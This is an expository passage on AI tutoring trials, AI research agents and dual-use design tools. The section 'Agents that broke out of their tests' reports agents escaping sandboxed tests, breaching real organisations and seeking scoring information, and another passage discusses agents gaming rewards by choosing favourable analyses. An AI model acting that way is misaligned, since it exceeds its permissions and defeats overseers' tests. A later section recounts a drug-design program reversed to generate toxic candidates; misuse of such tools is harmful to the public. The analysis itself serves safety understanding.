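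A trial in Sierra Leone avoided this problem by replacing some ordinary lessons with lessons that used AI. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026), describes the trial, which enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Google's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons, with two pupils to a device. Those classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). The same teachers taught both kinds of class, according to the trial's registration by Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2026), *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*. Better teachers therefore can't explain the result, though teachers may have put more effort into the new lessons.

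The LearnLM team equates the gain from about 15 hours with a chatbot with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra schooling. The figure is so large because the conversion assumes that pupils in poorer countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year. Stronger pupils benefited more, with the effect growing by 0.195 SD for each additional SD in a pupil's starting score. A pupil one SD below average would have gained about 0.06 SD, and a pupil one SD above average about 0.45 SD.

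AI can also assist a human tutor. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied 783 online maths tutors, about half of whom had a button that suggested replies to a pupil's mistake. Over seven weeks, 1,013 American pupils in grades 3 to 6 worked with whichever tutor was free. Pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson when the tutor had the button, and up to 9 points more likely with less effective tutors. The tool costs about $20 per tutor a year. The researchers had planned to judge it by year-end test scores but gave this up because pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the button. They roughly estimate a gain of 0.024 SD from a full year of use, less than a tenth of the gain in Sierra Leone.

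*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a 2025 paper by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a British trial in which an AI wrote messages to pupils and human tutors checked them. The trial followed 165 pupils in five schools for seven weeks. Pupils who made a mistake received either a written hint or a chat, and the software randomly chose whether a person or the AI led each chat. Tutors approved about three quarters of the AI's 3,617 drafts with at most a tiny change, and found only five factual errors. Pupils then got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time after a chat with the AI, 60.7% after a chat with a person and 56.2% after a hint. The interval for the AI's lead over human tutors runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the AI may have been no better than the human tutors. These results are also for an AI whose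 work was always checked by a qualified teacher.

*StudentBench* (2026) tested more independent AI tutors, which decided what to teach, planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems for the GRE, an admissions exam for American graduate schools. Students gained about as much from them as from human tutors, in that the difference in learning gains was within 0.25 standard deviations. This margin is generous, because many effects in education are smaller.

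The largest trial involved 7,200 students at 19 universities over three semesters. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let teachers design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied statistics and data analysis. Some classes started at once and others a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59). Among students who said what they valued about the tools, almost half mentioned practice and exam preparation. Part of the gain may therefore reflect better preparation for a particular exam, but this is also true of much ordinary teaching.

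### When practice with AI makes pupils worse

Two of the researchers in that trial, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had earlier produced the best-known evidence of harm. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, covered nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second with a version that gave hints and drew on material from teachers, and a third with only textbooks and notes.

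KQED reports in *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test they then took without it. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as pupils without AI. The practice results alone would have made both chatbots look successful.

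Adults show a similar pattern when they can choose how to use AI. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as carbon capture and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Those who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the second result could more easily be due to chance. Most users asked the AI to explain things, but about 9% only had it do the work for them. Graders rated this group's first essays 1.5 SD above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everybody wrote without help. This group probably had fewer than ten people, and weaker students may have been more likely to use AI this way.

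The Turkish chatbots provide better evidence about design because they ran on the same model but had different instructions. Tutors seem to help more when they ask the pupil to attempt the problem first, give hints instead of solutions, and can draw on the teacher's answers and knowledge of common mistakes. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards different uses of the same AI. In four of them, steering people towards explanations or their own work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no clear benefit. Hints may prevent harm without improving learning, as in Turkey.

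The time pupils spend working probably matters too. In Sierra Leone and in the British schools, the AI sessions took place during lessons, so pupils who got an answer quickly still had to keep working. At home, they can stop early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, and concludes that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study isn't a randomised trial, and four of its authors work for the platform's owner, McGraw Hill.

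### Dependence, flattery and children's data

Pupils may not notice that they depend on a tutor. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students without AI guessed that it would have raised their second test score by 25.5 percentage points. The actual effect was 3.9 points. Microsoft's evidence review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), warns that overdependence can also impair memory. Teachers can rely on AI too much as well. Sungu told FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, that teachers in his latest Turkish study seemed to use AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little thought, and that the material wasn't good enough.

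Flattery is harder to measure. Developers often train chatbots on users' approval, and people tend to like praise and agreement. A pupil with a wrong answer may well prefer a tutor that calls it nearly right. In the British trial, 44% of the human tutors' corrections changed the pace of the conversation, often because pupils had lost patience with the AI's questions. If a company trained its AI tutor on pupils' ratings, the tutor would probably ask fewer questions, and pupils might learn less. Li and colleagues found that learning improved while course ratings did not, so ratings seem a poor guide to how well a tutor works.

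AI tutors also collect what children write. The researchers in Sierra Leone recorded and analysed 113,344 messages, after software had removed details that could identify a pupil. Tutor CoPilot removed names before it sent text to an outside language model. Removing names is sensible, but it doesn't always make a message anonymous. A lonely 13-year-old may tell a tutor about trouble at home, and those details could identify the child. Few parents would want a company to keep a record of every mistake their child made in ten years of school.

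None of these risks requires an AI system to act by itself. The chatbot in Turkey did what pupils asked, and nobody meant any harm, so the result was not an example of agentic risk or misuse. A system without goals, such as Scientist AI, could have the same effect if pupils used it to answer their homework questions.

### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Li and colleagues couldn't tell which of their many AI tools worked best, because even 7,200 students were too few. In a simple trial, researchers need about

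$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

pupils in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$. If one tutor is better than another by 0.05 SD, that means 6,400 pupils per group, and more if the researchers assign whole classes. AI could therefore help education research a good deal if it reduced the number of trials or the number of pupils.

One idea is to have a language model predict an experiment's result. Luke Hewitt and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They took 70 survey experiments on Americans, had the model answer as people of different backgrounds might, and compared the average answers in each experimental group. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have memorised. The model tended to overestimate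 the effects, but a laboratory with fifty messages to test could still use such predictions to pick the ten most promising.

Effects are much harder to predict in schools than in survey experiments. In a survey experiment, people read a text and answer questions within minutes, whereas a maths programme lasts months and its effect depends on whether teachers use it as intended. School programmes also have similar effects, so a method that can distinguish a persuasive message from a useless one may be unable to rank two programmes with effects of 0.08 and 0.12 SD. In addition, language models learn from writing about education, which includes many confident claims that later trials contradicted.

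A safer method keeps the real trial and uses the model only to reduce noise. If predictions explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in scores that other data leave unexplained, a trial with $n$ pupils becomes about as precise as one with

$$\frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

pupils. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested this on a trial of an algebra program by having a model guess which of two pupils would score higher. The guesses were worth 3% more pupils, which means that $R^2$ was about 0.03. Instead of 12,800 pupils, the comparison of two tutors above would need about 12,400. The model could add so little because the pupils had taken a similar exam before the trial, and their earlier scores already predicted the later ones well.

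Wrong predictions from a language model need not distort a trial's result. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) warns that such predictions can be imprecise and biased, and offers a method for using them anyway. Methods of this kind rely on information from before the trial. Because researchers assign pupils at random, errors from this information don't favour either group.

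### Simulated students

Researchers can also use a language model to simulate students. In *Generative Students* (2024), Xinyi Lu and Xu Wang gave GPT-4 profiles of 45 imaginary students, listing which concepts each had mastered and which they confused, and had it answer 20 multiple-choice questions as each student. The questions the simulated students found hard were largely the ones real students found hard. A teacher can use the simulated answers to fix a badly worded question before any class sees it. This saves time, but only on a small part of research.

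The simulation is less realistic when researchers need a whole class. Yunting Liu, Shreya Bhandari and Zachary Pardos compared six language models with college algebra students in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024). No single model's answers showed as wide a range of ability as the students' did, although a mixture of models came closer. Today's models are far better at algebra than those six, which probably makes it harder for them to make the mistakes a struggling 14-year-old would.

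A more basic problem is that the simulated student doesn't learn. When a model playing a confused pupil writes "Oh, now I get it" after an explanation, it is producing what a pupil in a transcript might write. This doesn't show that a real pupil would understand the explanation or remember it a week later. Simulated students may be good enough to detect a tutor that gives away answers or writes angry replies, but they can't replace trials that measure whether people learn.

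### Analysing lessons and essays automatically

Lessons are easier to record than to analyze. To study how Tutor CoPilot changed the way tutors taught, Wang and colleagues had to classify more than 350,000 chat messages. They had GPT-4 label 3,000 of them, corrected the labels by hand, and trained smaller models to classify the rest. At ten seconds a message, one person would have needed about 970 hours to classify them all. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise than those without it.

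Such measurements can also reach teachers while a course is still running. In a randomised trial with 1,136 instructors of an online programming course, Dora Demszky and colleagues tested automated feedback on how often instructors built on what students said (*Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?*, 2023). Instructors who received it did so 13% more. The evidence that students benefited was only suggestive.

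Of the three methods, this one comes closest to speeding up research today. It has two weaknesses. A probing question is not the same as learning, so researchers still need test scores. And the software's mistakes can distort the comparison between groups. Suppose that a program gives each essay a score equal to its true quality plus an error. The effect it measures is then

$$\text{true effect} + (\text{average error with the programme} - \text{average error without it})$$

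If pupils in a writing programme learn to use longer words, and the scoring software gives more credit for long words than teachers do, the programme will look more effective than it is.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows how large the problem can be. It rescored essays from a trial of a literacy programme in American elementary schools, where human grading had shown an effect of 0.44 SD. Scores from every language model also showed a positive effect, but its size varied substantially between models. Researchers could not have chosen the right model by checking how well its scores matched the human ones. The model with the highest correlation, 0.73, gave a fairly modest effect, while one with a correlation of 0.65 gave the largest. The correlation reflects scoring errors across all the essays, whereas the bias in the estimated effect depends on whether those errors differ between the trial's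 two groups.

### Short trials and slow schools

There is a fairly good case for using AI as a tutor, at least where teachers choose how pupils use it, but a much weaker one for using it to speed up research on learning. Software has shortened some trials, but mostly because pupils now do their exercises on platforms that record every answer. These platforms could run such trials on a textbook exercise just as well. Eedi, one such platform, could assign a human or an AI tutor separately for each session, and had results after seven weeks with only five schools. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes similarly quick trials of Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that British pupils take at 16, and presents them as a way for research to keep up with the technology.

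Short trials work only for outcomes that appear quickly. Parents and governments care whether children finish school, find work and can still do the maths at 25, which takes years to find out. None of the trials here followed pupils for that long. The technology also changes too quickly for long trials. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model behind the tutor after six weeks. By the end of a five-year study, the product being tested would no longer be available.

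Low adoption also limits how much AI tutors can help. The LearnLM team notes that voluntary take-up of new educational tools often stays around 5%. If one pupil in twenty used a tutor that raised scores by 0.25 SD, the average across all pupils would rise by about 0.01 SD. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the AI classes reached the full 12 hours because their teachers had put the chatbot into the timetable. This required a day's training for every teacher and a tablet or computer for every two pupils.

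## AI agents that carry out research

In early 2025, as technology companies began promoting AI agents, Yoshua Bengio said that AI for science and medicine was not agentic. He had warned against agents at the World Economic Forum that January, according to Business Insider's *An AI 'godfather' is raising a red flag over AI agents* (2025). In a podcast recorded in Davos the same month, he said that the scenarios in which AI goes badly wrong "all rely on agency", as quoted in Newsio's *‘Dangerous proposition’* (2025). If he was right on both points, the world could give up agents without setting back scientific or medical research.

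His description of science fits AlphaFold, the AI weather models and most of the tools for designing drugs and materials. The A-Lab, which chose its own next experiments, was already an exception in 2023. In February 2025, Google presented a team of agents that generate research hypotheses. By November 2025, FutureHouse and a closely related company had built agents that also analyse data.

### Google's Co-Scientist

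Co-Scientist starts from a research goal in ordinary language and returns ranked hypotheses, with plans for testing them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe how several agents, all built on Google's language model Gemini 2.0, divide the work:

1. A supervisor turns the goal into criteria and a queue of tasks.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
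3. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for errors and novelty, as a journal's referee would.
4. A ranking agent holds a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
5. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the leading hypotheses.
6. A meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, and passes them on to the other agents.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two hypotheses have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected probability that A wins is

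$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a hypothesis that is 200 points ahead should win about 76% of the time.

Over 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's new hypotheses rose the longer the system ran. This is weak evidence of better science, because the same language model proposes the ideas and judges them. Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if the four systems were ranked at random.

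Laboratory tests are more informative. The team had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for new cancer treatments, and gave oncologists its 30 best candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The oncologists picked five, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a phase 2 trial in leukaemia patients.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three from the list, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved growth in one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while non-leukaemia cells needed 180. That gap could allow a dose that kills the cancer and spares other cells. The other three leukaemia lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so for two of the four lines, the drug harmed the non-leukaemia cells at a lower dose than the cancer.

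Four of the eight single drugs worked to some degree. Of seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist proposed, two were clearly more effective than their individual drugs in both cell lines tested. These results are hard to judge because nobody tested eight drugs that the same experts would have picked without the system. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish but still have to get through the whole drug development process.

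In another test, Co-Scientist proposed three targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of those drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer treatment.

Researchers at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. The DNA gets packed into virus-like particles, which can use tails from many different viruses to enter new hosts. The researchers gave the AI system Co-Scientist the question and a little background, and two days later it listed this explanation first.

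The system's top hypothesis saved no time in this case because the team already had the answer, but the result suggests that the system could have given them the right idea much earlier. The test was easier than ordinary research in one respect, because the researchers knew that their question had an answer specific enough to find, which a scientist starting a new project doesn't know. The team would also have needed to do the same laboratory work to find out that the top hypothesis was right.

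Google DeepMind (2026) opened Co-Scientist to individual researchers in May 2026, when *Nature* published the work.

### Robin and a drug for failing eyesight

Unlike this form of Co-Scientist, FutureHouse's Robin analyses experimental results, so it can use one round to plan the next. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, which has few treatments and is a leading cause of blindness in rich countries.

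Robin started with only the name of the disease. It searched 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms and proposed a way to test drugs against each. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal was to help the cells behind the retina clear away debris, which they do less well with age. Robin then searched about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs, which it ranked in the same way.

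The researchers tested the top five on cultured cells. Robin had recommended feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. They uploaded the measurements and told Robin what kind of analysis to run. Its data agent, Finch, wrote and ran the code, and could repeat an analysis ten times so that Robin could look for a consensus. One drug, Y-27632, made the cells take up more beads.

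Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug affected. The researchers did so, and Finch found that a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells had become three times as active. Robin also proposed a second round of drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

Finch calculated that ripasudil increased the uptake of beads 7.5-fold, but a scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The scientist had also subtracted the background signal, but there was very little of it, so this step doesn't seem to explain the difference. Both analyses found that the drug worked, but an increase of 75% is a much more modest discovery than one of 650%. Ghareeb and colleagues report no overall error rate that would show how often Finch is this far off.

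The discovery was also fairly close to existing knowledge. A paper in Robin's search had already shown that Y-27632 helps these cells take up debris, and ripasudil blocks the same enzyme. Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had proposed such a drug for the dry form of the disease. The work is useful, and a person might not have done it for years. But ripasudil still needs preclinical and clinical tests for this use, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026).

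According to the paper's methods section, Robin was originally an agent that could call its tools in any order, but it almost always used the same order. The team therefore replaced that part with a fixed script, which was more stable and easier to use. Finch still decided how to carry out each analysis, so Robin kept some agency. But the freedom to plan the project had added almost nothing, which is the most interesting detail for Bengio's claim.

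### Kosmos and its error rate

Kosmos has much more freedom. It comes from Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company whose research leaders also work at FutureHouse. A scientist provides a dataset and a broad objective, but can't intervene until the run is over. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe runs of up to 12 hours and 20 cycles. In each cycle, agents carry out up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and some searching the literature. They write summaries into a shared record, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. When it rates the objective as complete, it writes up its findings, linking each statement to the code or paper behind it.

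An average run involves 166 data analyses, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. If an expert needs two hours for an analysis and 15 minutes for a paper, the same work would take

$$\frac{166 \times 2 + 1{,}500 \times 0.25}{174} \approx 4.1 \text{ months}$$

at 174 working hours a month. Seven academic groups that collaborated with the developers gave a higher estimate, of 6.1 months on average. FutureHouse's claim of six months' work in a day, which implied a speed-up factor of about 180, appears to rest on estimates like these. The first method counts everything Kosmos did as necessary, though a good scientist might have reached the same finding with ten analyses. The second depends on what people remember or imagine about their own speed.

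Kosmos is the only one of the three systems with a published error rate. Experts checked 102 statements from three reports, without seeing the code or papers behind them, and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements about data, 82.1% for statements about the literature and 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. Judging from these percentages, the experts checked only 19 interpretations and found 11 accurate, so the true accuracy rate for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones.

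Each discovery that Kosmos writes up contains about 25 claims. At the average error rate, about five of them are wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. A run produces three or four write-ups, each based on eight or nine tasks. If a scientist spends two hours redoing each task, checking four write-ups takes about 68 hours, or 0.4 months. Even if we accept the estimate of 6.1 months, the speed-up for this part of the project falls from 180-fold to about 15-fold. That is still large, but most of the remaining time is human checking, which a faster agent would not shorten.

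Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries made by Kosmos. Three reproduce what people had already found, and the other four add something new. One of the three concerns perovskite solar cells, a cheap alternative to silicon that is hard to make reliably. Kosmos identified humidity during heating as the most important factor, as the original researchers had. It also found that the current fell steadily as solvent vapour increased. The researchers had not reported this, but they then confirmed it.

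In a study of heart scarring, Kosmos and a human analysis each identified 32 proteins that might influence the scarring, and 31 of them were the same. The scientists had told Kosmos which statistical software to use. When one of its analyses failed for technical reasons, Kosmos moved on to another without fixing the first. Kosmos also proposed a genetic mechanism at a site that doesn't match the current databases.

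The most original discovery is that, as mice age, nerve cells in a part of the brain where Alzheimer's disease often starts make less of the enzymes that keep an "eat me" signal off their surface, so immune cells may remove the cells. The researchers who collected the data hadn't noticed this. They found the same pattern in a second set of mouse data, though weaker, and a similar trend in human brains. These are all correlations, so someone would have to block or restore the enzymes in living animals to show that they matter.

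### How agentic the three systems are

All three systems are AI research agents, so Bengio's description of AI for science was out of date within the year. They differ a good deal in how much they can do.

| System | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Broad | Searches the web, queries other AI models, writes proposals | Towards a goal that the scientist can change during the run |
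| Robin | Broad, but set up for drug discovery | Searches the literature, writes and runs code | Towards a treatment, through a mostly fixed sequence of steps |
| Kosmos | Broad | Searches the literature, writes and runs code on data that people supply | Towards a research objective, with tasks of its own choosing for up to 12 hours |

None of the agents in these studies could operate laboratory equipment, but this limitation is changing the fastest. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated chemical reactor in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*. Co-Scientist designed a safe way to make MXenes, a family of extremely thin materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to them. Given the A-Lab's experience, it would be wise to have a chemist identify that product. Co-Scientist's developers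 also say that a long-term aim is a fully closed loop, in which the system runs experiments and learns from them.

### Larger claims in 2026

The models behind such agents have improved greatly since then, and the claims made about them have grown. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that, in September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed only the last step, or less.

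In cases like this, it is hard to tell afterwards where an idea came from, because a model can pick it up from its user, its training data or a web search. Mitchener and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their reproductions of a finding, about how nerve cells connect, because the original manuscript was already online. They repeated the run with models trained before the manuscript appeared and got the same main results. A company that claims a discovery could also repeat the run with older models and publish everything people told the model.

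Mathematics avoids part of the problem because a computer can check a proof. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hasn't released (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. For those, mathematicians only have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, so they are best treated as unverified for now.

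AI research should suit agents well, since the experiments run on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another company's model had a similar result. These are only two cases, and people who have answered a question themselves may judge another answer harshly. Still, the findings are consistent with those for Kosmos, which was much better at running analyses than at interpreting them.

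### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people wouldn't be content with systems that only answer questions. His first reason, an economic one, was that an AI that acts by itself doesn't have to wait for a person to read its advice, so companies that use one will outcompete those that don't. Bengio largely agrees about the incentive, saying of the companies' investment in agents, "That's where they can make the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026).

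Branwen's second reason, that agents will also be better at understanding the world, is more troubling for Scientist AI. The skills that let a system choose good actions also let it choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, and which databases or programs to consult. A pure tool is limited to the data and computation that people give it.

The advantage from choosing data can be enormous. Suppose that solar cells fail above some level of humidity, and a laboratory wants to know which of 1,000 possible levels it is. If it tests cells at randomly chosen levels, it will need something like 1,000 tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, each result rules out half the possibilities, and it needs only

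$$\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$$

tests. (This assumes that every test gives a clear answer, which real ones don't.)

Later developments also partly support Branwen on computation. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that companies now train models by trial and error to reason privately before they answer, which helps on problems with checkable answers. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he says that agency may be the most significant gap between today's AI and human-level intelligence, apart from control of a body.

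### Letting people run the experiments

In reply to the argument about data, Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor can rank possible experiments by information gain, and people can run the best one. In the humidity example, a test in the middle of the range has the highest information gain. The laboratory can find that test by following this simple rule, so it doesn't need an AI that has goals.

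The solar-cell data that Kosmos analysed came from researchers who had used a narrow algorithm to choose each new set of conditions based on earlier results. The algorithm worked in a closed loop, so it had some agency, but it had no information about the world beyond a few settings such as temperature and humidity. Branwen is right that choosing data helps, but doing so doesn't require a general agent.

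An agent that doesn't have to wait for a scientist's approval saves proportionally more time when experiments are short. Suppose an experiment lasts two days and a scientist needs two hours to read and approve the next proposal. Each round then takes 50 hours instead of 48, which is about 4% longer. If the experiment is a one-minute simulation and the scientist takes ten minutes, each round takes 11 minutes instead of one. Agents should therefore have the smallest advantage in medicine and agriculture, where experiments are slow, and the largest in mathematics and computer science.

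Scientists could probably supervise even Kosmos to some extent without losing much time. If a scientist spent 15 minutes on the plan for each of its 20 cycles, a run would take five hours longer, which is very little compared with the months it is supposed to save. But someone would have to be there every half hour or so, including at night. After ten sensible plans, that person may well approve the eleventh without reading it, and the system would then in practice be an agent again.

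No published experiment yet fairly compares AI agents that run research projects with AI models that only advise researchers. Such an experiment could give three teams the same data and laboratory budget, and give the first two the same language model. The first team's model would run the project as an agent, and the laboratory would carry out whatever it ordered. The second team would use the model only to estimate probabilities and rank experiments by information gain, then decide itself which ones to run. The third team would choose experiments without AI.

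Useful measures would be confirmed findings per experiment and per month. If Branwen is right that agency makes a system more intelligent, agents should learn more from each experiment than non-agentic systems do. If agents are only faster, they should produce more findings per month but not per experiment, and their lead should shrink as experiments get slower. Bengio's position would still hold in much of medicine, where experiments are often slow, if agents were only faster, but not if they learned more from each experiment.

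The evidence is mixed. A script could replace Robin's planning agent, which favours Bengio's view. Collaborators on Kosmos reported more valuable findings the longer it ran, which is consistent with Branwen's view, but nobody compared Kosmos with 200 analyses that a person had planned in advance.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

The danger from agents became less hypothetical in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the test was supposed to isolate them from one another. They seemed mainly to be looking for information on how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured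 tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026).

Bengio traces such behaviour to the two stages of ordinary training, imitation and reward. Human writers had goals, so a model that imitates them reproduces patterns that serve those goals. After developers have rewarded the model for completing tasks and pleasing raters, it acts as though the rewards were still coming. Information and control help with almost any task, so a capable system will tend to seek both without being asked. Agents whose goals overlap also have reason to cooperate.

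Bengio offers this account as a set of hypotheses, and says that words such as "seek" are shorthand for what training produces. The account explains fairly well why agents would try to learn how a test is scored. It is less useful for explaining why they got out, which also depended on how well the companies had secured the tests. Researchers could check the explanation about scoring by giving a model the same task and tools before and after training it on rewards. If he is right, attempts to get around the rules should become more common after that training, and the increase should be greater in larger models.

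The incidents don't show how often a research agent would do something similar. The agents involved were working on hacking tasks, so they had the skills and a reason to look for weaknesses. Robin and Kosmos work on biological data and aren't given hacking tasks. But their developers' tests measured the quality of the science and weren't designed to detect an agent that exceeded its permissions.

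The incidents show that instructions and a supposedly sealed test environment may not restrain a capable agent. That matters for laboratories because research agents use the same kind of general model. Robin ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gottweis and colleagues expect Co-Scientist to improve as newer models replace the one they used. A laboratory that switches to a newer model gets its scientific ability along with any unwanted behavior from its training. It then becomes more important to limit what agents can access and do, while developers are connecting them to more data and equipment.

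An agent could do damage in science just by learning to produce results that look good, without breaking into anything. Gottweis and colleagues suggest training Co-Scientist on feedback from people and experiments, and Mitchener and colleagues hope that training will give Kosmos better scientific taste. If the reward depends on a positive finding, an agent may learn to pick the analysis that produces one. Nothing suggests that Robin did this with ripasudil, but the gap between the 7.5-fold and 1.75-fold figures shows how much the choice of analysis can change a result. The simplest protection is to have someone else analyse the data whenever the result determines the agent's reward.

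## Biological design tools and their misuse

Agents carried out the break-ins of 2026, but an AI system that isn't an agent can also be dangerous if someone wants to use it to do harm. The best-known demonstration, from 2022, used a drug-design program of the same general kind as the one used to design rentosertib.

### A drug-design program with its score reversed

Drug designers normally set generative design tools to penalize predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina and colleagues rewarded it instead, and the program proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in six hours, as Suuberg recounts in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (2022). The candidates included known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. Urbina's team published the result as a warning and withheld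 the operational details. In *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), King's College London, where one team member worked, called the paper a "wake-up call" for drug designers.

The change did not make the program any more of an agent, because the harmful goal came entirely from the people using it. A ban on AI agents would not have affected the program.

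The program's narrowness keeps its agency low but also makes it harder to build in safeguards against misuse. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests because its training text includes a good deal about what poisons do to people, but a program trained only on molecules and scores has no data from which to infer why someone wants a toxic molecule.

But nobody synthesised or tested any of the 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. Some of the predictions are probably too high, because a program that searches for the highest score will also find molecules whose toxicity it overestimates. A person would still need the ingredients, equipment and skill to make the substance without being killed by it. Even the MIT antibiotics team, with professional chemists and no need for secrecy, couldn't get most of its shortlisted gonorrhoea compounds made.

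The comparison with medicine is only partly reassuring. Most of the years spent on a new drug go into showing that it is safe and that it works. Someone making a poison does not need to show that it is safe, so testing may limit AI's benefit to attackers less than it limits the benefit to patients.

Chris von Csefalvay argued in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that the alarm was overdone because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. He seems right about the immediate danger. Someone who wants to poison people has long been able to read about substances that work, so a list of untested ones doesn't help much. The more lasting lesson is that the researchers had to change very little. The same reversal is possible with other design tools, some of which now design living things.

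### AI-designed viruses that kill bacteria

A genome language model learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, was trained to predict the next "letter" of DNA, using 9 trillion letters (base pairs) from all domains of life (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). Biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation damages a gene and to write new DNA.

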